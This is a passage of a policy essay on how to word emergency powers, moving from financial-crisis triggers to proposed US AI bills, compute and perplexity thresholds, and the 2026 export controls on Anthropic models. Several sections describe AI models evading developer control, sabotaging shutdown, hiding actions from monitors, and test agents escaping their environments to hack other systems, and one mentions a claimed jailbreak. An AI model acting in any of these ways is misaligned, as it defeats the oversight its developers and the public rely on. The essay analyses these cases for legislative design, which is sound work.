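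The time limits are the stronger proposal for financial powers. Judges would not have to decide when circumstances stop being unusual, and whoever wants the emergency to continue would have to act. But a two-week limit should apply only to new commitments. If a deposit guarantee might expire on day 14, depositors would have good reason to withdraw their money on day 13. The Fed's one-year limit under Regulation A already works this way, stopping new lending without cancelling existing loans.

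Review without deference is riskier in finance. A judge who decided months later that a bank run would not have spread could not easily undo the rescue, and officials might hesitate in the next crisis, as Menon fears. Congress could reduce that risk by letting courts declare a finding unlawful, or award compensation, without cancelling guarantees that people had relied on. Closer review is easier to justify for a power that takes property or closes a company, because someone directly bears the loss from a mistaken finding.

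### A checklist for a written finding

A finding should be complete before officials act on it. Under *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision, American courts judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so a memorandum staff finish after the vote may not count. Officials who have only an hour should begin with the evidence and the legal authority for the remedy, because these are the hardest to reconstruct later.

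1. Quote the trigger and make a separate finding on each part of it: the harm, its degree, its likelihood and how the power would help. Do not just repeat the statute's words.
2. Explain how you read any doubtful word and why that is the best reading, not merely a reasonable one.
3. If the trigger contains a technical term, use the measure that the term referred to when the legislature chose it. If that measure no longer exists, explain why yours is equivalent.
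4. Match the evidence to the trigger's verb, with current facts for "exists" and a forecast for "would".
5. Give the date and source of each important figure, and note which sources stand to gain. Include the best evidence against the finding and explain why it did not change the decision.
6. Compare the finding with the agency's published guidance. Where it departs from the guidance, acknowledge the departure and give the reason.
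7. Identify the statutory words that authorise each part of the remedy, including fees, shares and other conditions.
8. Explain why ordinary powers, or a narrower statute on the same subject, would not be enough.
9. Describe the main costs of acting and who will bear them, even if the statute does not clearly require it.
10. Set a date for ending or reviewing the action, and describe what would show that the emergency is over.

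## What the proposed AI emergency powers use as triggers

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wanted to stop foreigners from using two AI models. It had no emergency power written for AI, so it used export controls. The next month, members of Congress introduced two bills that would each create one. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to forecast a catastrophe before using its power. They could use the power in the AI Kill Switch Act only after an incident, although some of the incidents it lists involve no harm.

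### The export controls of June 2026

The two models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears but had released Fable, a restricted version, to the public that week. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company an "is-informed letter", a notice that a particular exporter needs a licence for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline.

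An administration official explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (get round its safeguards), and that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

These may have been good reasons, but outsiders had no written finding to check them against. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global. Export rules let Commerce issue such orders by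 letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach a prohibited use or user. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from most ordinary court review.

Commerce lifted the controls within about five weeks. Anthropic said it would restore Fable with additional cybersecurity safeguards (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objects that officials had to improvise with powers that Congress never designed for AI and that gave Anthropic no due process. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the order. The episode also points to a risk in drafting an AI trigger too narrowly, because officials who cannot meet it may turn to a looser one in another law.

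### "Imminent catastrophic risk"

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock's list of its main provisions on catastrophic risk contains no emergency order. Their next version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes one in section 8.

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

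The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation indicates its view of the bill in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, in turn, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

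- It gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition applies "imminent" to the risk itself, though most readers would take the word to mean that people could soon die. If a model might help someone make a pathogen three years from now, there may be a foreseeable and material risk today, so the risk is "present". On that reading, every catastrophic risk is imminent as soon as it exists, so the word adds nothing.

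A court might resist that result, because judges try to avoid readings that make a word redundant. They could point to another part of section 8, which lets the Secretary skip giving the company notice only if "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" rules it out. That implies that some imminent risks leave time for notice. But judges also tend to follow a statute's own definitions. After *Loper Bright*, they would not have to accept the Secretary's reading.

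Although the trigger uses figures, officials would have to forecast the size of a disaster that had not happened rather than measure anything. The bill also does not define how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so it is unclear whether a 1 per cent chance of 200 deaths would meet the trigger. One advantage is that nobody could watch a public number approach a threshold and rush to act first, as investors did with money market funds.

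#### A definition from a transparency law

Most of the definition comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Obernolte and Trahan kept its figures, the phrase "foreseeable and material" and most of its list, and added cyber weapons.

A vague test of likelihood does little damage in SB 53, because a company that applies it too widely only writes a longer document. Under section 8, a mistake could shut down a product that millions of people use. Suppose that acting would prevent a loss of $1 billion. By the formula from the worked example, p > F/(F + M), a report that costs $1 million is worthwhile once the probability of the loss passes 0.1 per cent, but a shutdown that costs $100 million is worthwhile only above about 9 per cent. "Material" cannot sensibly describe both thresholds, and "imminent", the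 only word the sponsors added for emergencies, may not raise the standard.

The list of conduct also excludes some obvious disasters. If a hospital system built on a frontier model could miscalculate drug doses and kill 60 patients, the risk of such an error would probably not count, because the model would not have evaded anyone's control and a miscalculation is not murder. A stock market crash set off by trading agents would probably not count either, because the bill's definition of property leaves out "the loss of value of equity". But the list makes it harder for a Secretary to use the power against a company for political reasons and call the problem a catastrophe.

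Unlike the systemic risk exception, the trigger would not require a finding that the action would reduce the risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model even though the suspension might do nothing about copies that thieves had already taken. The suspension's effect matters only later, because the Secretary must lift an order once the model would be safe without it.

### Findings, deadlines and courts

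The Commerce Secretary alone would make the decision. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need that official's agreement. By contrast, the systemic risk exception can require ten people to agree.

Outside auditors could at least prompt the Secretary to look at a model. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors, who must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if they decide that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that some of these, such as loss of control of a model, must be reported even if they do no harm, and objects that officials could still act only on large events. That objection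 is slightly too harsh, because officials would need only a risk of a large event, not the event itself, and a small incident could be good evidence of that risk.

The Secretary can act in two stages. A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" that the trigger is met. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. This is a sensible way to hold officials to their own criteria, but a Secretary who never publishes methods doesn't have to include the assessment.

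| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company asks for a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days after receiving the order |
| The Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| The provisional order lapses | 45 days after the company receives it, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is earlier |
| A final order lapses | 90 days after the Secretary issues it, unless renewed on a new finding |

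At the hearing, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order, but may also choose the hearing officer. If the company asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order. A Secretary who misses that deadline cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, but it stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. No court may review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the company may never get a ruling on whether the trigger was met. The Secretary could therefore halt a model for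 45 days, longer than the June export controls lasted, with almost no risk of losing in court.

Some delay before review is reasonable, since a judge who suspended an order on the first day might release a dangerous model. The bill also handles the end of an emergency better than the financial statutes do. Each order must state the conditions for the Secretary to lift it, and each renewal must rest on the facts at that time. The Energy Department's repeated 90-day orders for the Campbell coal plant show why these requirements matter.

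#### Closing off other powers

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a company's frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from using another law to avoid the trigger, but only if they gave that ground for acting. The clause covers action taken "in whole or in substantial part" for that reason. An official could instead say that the purpose was to keep a sensitive product away from foreigners, which is what export controls are for. In a case like the one in June, a court would have to work out the government's real reason from an unpublished letter.

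### "Has occurred" in the AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require certain companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use that ability after finding that a "covered incident has occurred". The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

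A covered incident is any of four things, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down (the text does not actually limit this to sabotage by the system).
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
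- A "loss-of-control scenario" arises, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The words "has occurred" would not force officials to wait for a disaster, because only one of the four kinds requires any damage. An AI agent that hid one action from a monitoring program would be enough. Officials would still have to prove what the system did, and proving that it concealed an "intention" would be much harder than proving that it hid an action.

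The triggers on Lieu's list would often come too late to prevent misuse. If a model was helping someone design a biological weapon, but had concealed nothing and pursued no goal of its own, there might be no covered incident until at least ten people had died. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act on a forecast of the harm. The jailbreak that alarmed officials in June would also be difficult to fit into Lieu's list, because the danger was what people might do with Mythos.

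The bill does use forward-looking words elsewhere. When the Secretary writes rules about what companies must be able to do, the Secretary must consider measures for when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". The rules might therefore require a company to prepare for a risk that the Secretary has no power to order it to act on.

The past tense causes another problem, because a company whose agent once concealed something would still meet the trigger years later, whereas an emergency that "exists" can end. The bill puts no time limit on the finding or the order. The main restraint is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should make an order based on an old and minor incident hard to defend.

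A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, so it could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

| Part | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death, injury or property damage from listed conduct | Death, economic damage or listed behaviour |
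| Degree | More than 50 people or $1 billion | 10 deaths or $100 million, but no minimum for behaviour |
| Likelihood and tense | "present or impending" risk | Incident "has occurred" |
| Causal link | None when the order begins | Action must be "proportionate" |
| Decider | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Vote | None | None |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |

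#### An agent that escapes from a test

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for adding language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

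Whether the Kill Switch Act would cover a case like that depends on when the test ended. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment no longer controls an agent that has left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company could argue that the agent was still working on its test when it broke into someone else's computers. A penalty of up to $20 million a day would give it good reason to do so. The better reading is probably that the exclusion ends when the agent affects outsiders' systems, since the exclusion is meant to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely.

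The Secretary would then have to identify the kind of incident. A break-in might cause far less than $100 million in damage. If the agent broke in to complete the task its developer had set, the company could say that it intended the goal but not the method. The definition of loss of control partly addresses this argument, because it includes altering safety restrictions without permission and, in a "high-stakes context", disobeying instructions. So the bill could cover such an escape, but the Secretary would have to win arguments about whether two or three phrases apply.

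The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act has no exclusion for testing. The Commerce Secretary could treat the escape as evidence of what the model might do next, but would have to show a material risk of a far larger incident.

#### Models used only inside a company

The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use. Its basic tier applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. That tier has no minimum revenue, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, so a company that sold nothing could still receive an emergency order.

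The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it offers its technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that kept all its models to itself would be exempt, however capable they were. It is less clear whether the power reaches the internal models of a large company that also has public ones. The Secretary could argue that it does, because the company's sales make it a covered company and an expensive internal model is also "covered technology". The company could reply that "such technology" in the definition means the product it sells, and that it is covered only for that product.

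The bill also does not mention training. It lists stopping a system from running, cutting off users and shutting the system down. An order "may include" these actions, which leaves some room for others, but a Secretary who wanted to stop a training run would have to rely on that phrase.

### The computing-power line

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has one numerical threshold. A model is a "frontier model" only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, to train it. The Secretary has no power under section 8 over models below that threshold, whatever the evidence of danger. The power therefore requires both a model above the threshold and an open-worded finding. In the earlier invented example, requiring both was the worst design when missed emergencies did far more harm than false declarations.

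The threshold already looks too high for this purpose. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Mythos 5 or Fable 5 fell below the threshold, the Commerce Secretary could not have used section 8 against it in June.

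This comparison holds only if Anthropic and the bill count computing power the same way. The bill counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning. The original run alone is below the 10²⁶ line, but the bill's total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above it. Models far below the line would stay below it under either method, but the choice of method could change which side a model near the line falls on.

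Outsiders would struggle to check the total. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high. A Secretary deciding overnight would probably rely on the company's own figure, as bank regulators rely on figures from banks.

Under the bill, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, but the bill describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a model shows dangerous abilities halfway to that threshold, it is unclear whether the Secretary could stop the training run or would have to wait until it passed the threshold.

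#### A line that can only rise

The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years but may only increase it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best identifies dangerous models, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Advances in hardware and algorithms can justify opposite changes. Better hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models that are harmless exceed a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

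Suppose that each year, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Even if the Under Secretary saw at the first review that the threshold was roughly nine times too high for that ability, the Under Secretary would have no power to lower it.

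Companies do not want an agency to extend its own reach, and the same threshold determines who must publish safety documents and report incidents. The restriction makes sense for those duties because it limits how much the paperwork can grow. It is much harder to defend for an emergency power, which officials should rarely use but may need against a model that nobody expected to be dangerous.

The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in money, covering systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the price halves, the Kill Switch Act's threshold in operations doubles to about 10²⁶ without anyone changing the law. More efficient models would then also fall outside the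 definition, but the Secretary of Homeland Security must update it every year and can tighten or loosen it.

#### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold with milder consequences. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users, and can amend the threshold as technology changes.

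The European count of computing power is wider than the FRONTIER Act's in at least one respect. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes computing power used to generate synthetic training data, which the American bill does not mention. Two models with the same total under the American bill could therefore fall on different sides of the European threshold.

European officials use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to decide which models to watch, but crossing it does not halt anything. The tests for intervening are open-worded. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and can ask it to restrict or withdraw the model where that is "necessary and appropriate".

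## Drafting the trigger for an AI emergency finding

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors may soon have a chance to reword them. Senator Bernie Sanders also plans to bring back a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Anyone drafting an emergency power over AI has to settle the same parts of the trigger that Congress settled for banks. Suppose the power is to suspend one model, so that its developer must stop running, releasing or training it for a few weeks. A power to close a company would need a stricter trigger.

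### Where the comparison with finance is weak

In March 2023 officials could look at share prices, balance sheets and withdrawals, and supervisors had been examining the failing banks for years. An official judging an AI model has much less evidence. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews each provision of OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law and points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Evaluators have not agreed on methods for testing hacking or weapons-related abilities either. OpenAI proposed that a federal centre develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

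Timing is a bigger problem. A government that guarantees deposits on Sunday can still stop a run that began on Thursday. But if thieves have copied a model, suspending the original doesn't stop the copies. To act in time, the government may have to act before the model has hurt anyone, and perhaps before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

Lawsuits are also much more likely than after a bank rescue, because a suspension takes a product away from a company and its customers.

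Financial thresholds are a poor guide for AI because they depend on measurements that don't exist for AI. The lessons about votes, reasons and deadlines carry over better because they come from how officials behave under pressure. Officials in any field could announce a decision before making the finding, or keep renewing an emergency.

### What harm to name

Congress named no harm in Section 13(3). A drafter who copied that approach could let the Secretary act in "an AI emergency" without saying what harm would qualify. Those words might be read broadly. On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency", citing a threat to the economy and the possible loss of millions of jobs. His declaration changed no law because, as Gioino notes, only the president can declare a national emergency. But a president who agreed with him could use such a trigger to suspend a model because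 its skill at office work threatened jobs.

Both AI bills instead list things a model might do. Officials can check a list more easily, but it misses some cases, such as the hospital system that miscalculates drug doses. Congress had the same problem with the SEC's emergency power, which it designed around the 1987 crash and had to widen after September 2001.

A safer trigger would specify the harm and leave open how it comes about. The harm could be death or serious injury on a large scale, or the loss of essential services such as electricity, water and payments. The statute can expressly exclude job losses, competition and falling share prices. This would also exclude a market crash set off by AI trading agents, but the SEC and the Federal Reserve already have emergency powers for markets.

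The drafter also has to connect the model to the harm. "Caused by" is too strict for misuse, where a person does the damage with a model's help, while "related to AI" covers almost anything. The FRONTIER Act's phrase, "materially contribute", is a reasonable standard between the two. The trigger should also require a finding that suspending the model would reduce the risk, a requirement the FRONTIER Act omits.

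### "Has occurred", "would" or "could"

A trigger that uses the words "has occurred" works for fines and lawsuits, but it is poorly suited to an emergency power if the first incident may also be the worst. In finance, officials could protect depositors before a panic had spread because the trigger used the word "would". That wording requires a forecast, and officials overseeing AI have far less evidence on which to base one.

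If officials wait for that evidence, they may need even stronger evidence to justify acting. Suppose a suspension costs $100 million and a model could cause $10 billion of harm. While the developer holds the only copy, a suspension would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, or $9 billion. By the rule p > F/(F + M), officials should act once the probability of the harm passes about 1.1 per cent. If thieves then copy the model, a suspension might prevent only 5 per cent of the harm, or $500 million, and the probability needed rises to about 17 per cent.

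Officials who acted on every 1.1 per cent risk would be wrong about 90 times for each time they were right, and companies and judges would soon stop believing them. The word "could" also gives officials too much discretion, because it permits action on both a 1 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk, and nobody can reliably tell the two apart in a new kind of model.

"Substantial risk" is probably the best available phrase, with a sentence explaining that a risk may be substantial even if the harm is unlikely. The drafter can also require a finding that delay would make the harm much harder to prevent. Officials would then have to explain why they could not wait for more evidence, which is usually the main issue.

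### How bad the harm must be

Both bills use exact figures for deaths and damage. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 50 deaths, but nobody can forecast whether a cyberattack on a hospital would kill 40 people or 60. In 2008 and 2023, officials applied the word "serious" without a number and were still able to act.

If a drafter writes "serious" and leaves an agency to define it later, the definition may take years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap, since its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", which it never defines.

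Examples in the statute would help. Congress could write "serious harm, such as the deaths of dozens of people or the loss of electricity to a city for several days". A judge could compare a new case with the examples, and officials would not have to forecast an exact toll. But the examples would make it harder to include harm of a quite different kind, however bad it is.

The degree of harm required should also depend on what officials may do. Congress could allow a 72-hour suspension for "significant" harm and require "serious" harm for anything longer, much as American exchanges respond to a 7 per cent fall with only a pause in trading. Officials might then issue one short suspension after another, so each new one should require new facts.

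### What a number should do

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a condition, which is the riskiest choice if missing an emergency would do much more harm than declaring a false one. A presumption is safer, but it would give developers good reason to stay just below the threshold. A threshold that prompts a review would give them less reason to do so, but officials could review a model and still do nothing.

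Whichever role the drafter picks, someone has to choose what to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic argued about one possible measure in late November and early December 2026.

#### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is the nearest thing AI has to a bank's capital ratio. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. On 30 November, his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI was proposing commitments between companies, not a legal trigger.

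The measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in an unseen passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it assigns probability p to the actual next token, its loss on that token is −ln p. The pretraining loss, L, is the average over the passage, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. Lower values of either mean better prediction. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to picking at random among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

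A perplexity threshold would avoid one fault of a computing-power threshold. If better algorithms let developers train a strong model with less computing power than the threshold, the model's loss would still show how good it was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for roughly this reason.

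Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The most damaging objection to a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing good code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) adds another of Kaplan's examples, GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase makes a similar point about OpenAI's graph, which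 shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a milder version might go unnoticed. If a developer made a model assign one token in a hundred a probability a million times too low, its loss would rise by about 0.14 (0.01 × ln 1,000,000).

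Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A rise of 0.14 in loss would therefore conceal nearly eleven months of improvement at the new rate, or more than six years at the old one.

The change of pace would also have caused any fixed limit to be reached much sooner than the old rate implied. If a drafter in January 2026 had set the limit at 0.1 below the best loss at the time, OpenAI would have taken about four and a half years to reach it at the old rate, but would take less than eight months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that some of the acceleration is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data is a small sample.

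Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he thinks models are more likely to learn unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises helped cause some recent incidents. The companies' shift to reinforcement learning would resemble how managers of money market funds reacted to their 30 per cent line.

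The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss and also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The most important question is how far developers can improve existing models by reinforcement learning alone. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could create a superhuman AI researcher this way, in which case a limit on loss would delay this only slightly.

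They still support the limit, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the limit later. They want a reasonable third party to settle disputes about it, but Pachocki did not say who that would be. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods during the pause. If a company then broke the limit, or the others agreed to relax it, that company could use all of those methods at once.

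All this favours using loss as a prompt for review, so that an unusually large fall in loss from one model to the next could oblige officials to examine the new model. The comparison should stay within one company, because developers divide text into tokens differently and their loss figures are not comparable. Other candidates come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. Officials could not tell from any of these figures whether a particular model is dangerous.

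### Why ordinary powers are not enough

Emergency powers tend to replace ordinary ones unless officials have to explain why the ordinary ones would not work. Congress required such an explanation in Title II, where the Treasury Secretary must find that no viable private alternative exists. Poole's calendar test, based on whether Congress has time to act, would be too easy to satisfy for AI because Congress rarely legislates on it quickly; Sanders's bill, for example, has not moved since September.

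A better test would start with a request to the developer, which can switch off a model faster than any official. The trigger could require the Secretary to ask the developer to act within, say, 12 hours and to record its answer. In June the administration asked Anthropic to pause its release before turning to export controls, but no published finding records the exchange. The drafter should allow an exception where a warning would make things worse, for instance if the developer might move the model abroad.

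The value of this test depends on what ordinary law allows. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal centre would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the centre had the staff to keep up. An emergency order would then be the only way to stop the release of a model that the centre had not finished evaluating, and Congress could create emergencies by underfunding the centre. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, which would leave fewer cases for an emergency power.

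### Who must agree

Unlike the systemic risk exception, each AI bill leaves the decision to one Secretary. Requiring a second Secretary's consent would add little, because the president can dismiss both. A panel of technical experts with fixed terms would be more independent.

A panel has its own problems. Khan warns that a body with discretion over its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. She counts roughly five frontier companies, so many people qualified for the panel will have worked for one of them. Congress could at least exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or its competitors. A vote doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. No member of the FDIC's board asked a question at the March 2023 meeting.

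Speed matters too, and experts may be hard to reach on a Saturday night, so one official could order a 72-hour suspension that would lapse unless two-thirds of the panel confirmed it. Congress should also say what happens when panel seats are empty, as it did for the Federal Reserve.

### Written reasons

The earlier checklist for a written finding applies to AI with a few changes. Other people could copy the methods in a full account of how users got around a model's safeguards, so only the company, the court and the relevant committees of Congress should receive the whole finding. The public should get a summary that names the model, the harm and each part of the trigger. Even that summary would contain much more than the government published in June.

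Most of the evidence will come from the developer, which has an interest in continuing, or from a competitor, which may have an interest in stopping the developer. In June the alarm about Mythos came from another company. The finding should identify who supplied the main evidence and what they stood to gain. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They could supply evidence that comes from neither the company nor a rival, but Congress would have to make the arrangement compulsory before it could rely on it.

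Publishing the reasons too early can also defeat the order. If anyone can download a model, a notice that officials may suspend it gives people a reason to download it immediately, much as investors hurried to leave money funds before a gate could restrict withdrawals. Once thousands of people have a copy, officials will struggle to show that a suspension would reduce the risk. The order should therefore take effect no later than the announcement.

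### When the emergency ends

The Federal Reserve already found it hard to judge whether an emergency "continues to exist". For AI, the question may have no useful answer, because a model's abilities do not pass as a bank panic does, and other developers may soon match them.

An order could instead end when the suspension no longer does any good. This might be when the developer shows an independent tester that a specified safeguard works, or when similar models are so widely available that suspending one makes no difference. The order should also have an end date. For example, it could last 14 days and be renewable once on a new finding, after which the government would need an ordinary power or a new law to continue the suspension.

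A final end date carries risks. A dangerous model could return to service because Congress was slow, and a company might wait out a short suspension instead of fixing anything. But without a final date, the government could keep renewing the suspension, as it did with the 90-day orders that kept the Campbell coal plant open. A country that wants to decide which models companies may release should pass a licensing law rather than use emergency orders.

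### The worry about political use

Officials could use an open-worded trigger against a company they dislike. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the government's actions in June as a de facto licensing scheme. It says that the consequences of breaking safety rules should not depend on "political whims" and calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for pausing a model. ARI also reports that the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Anthropic, by contrast, received a legal order. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but outsiders have no findings to compare.

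A few safeguards would make favouritism harder:

- The finding must explain why the order does not cover other models with similar abilities.
- The government may not attach conditions unrelated to the danger, such as demands about prices, political content or shares in the company.
- A court may award compensation if the finding was unreasonable, even after the suspension has ended.

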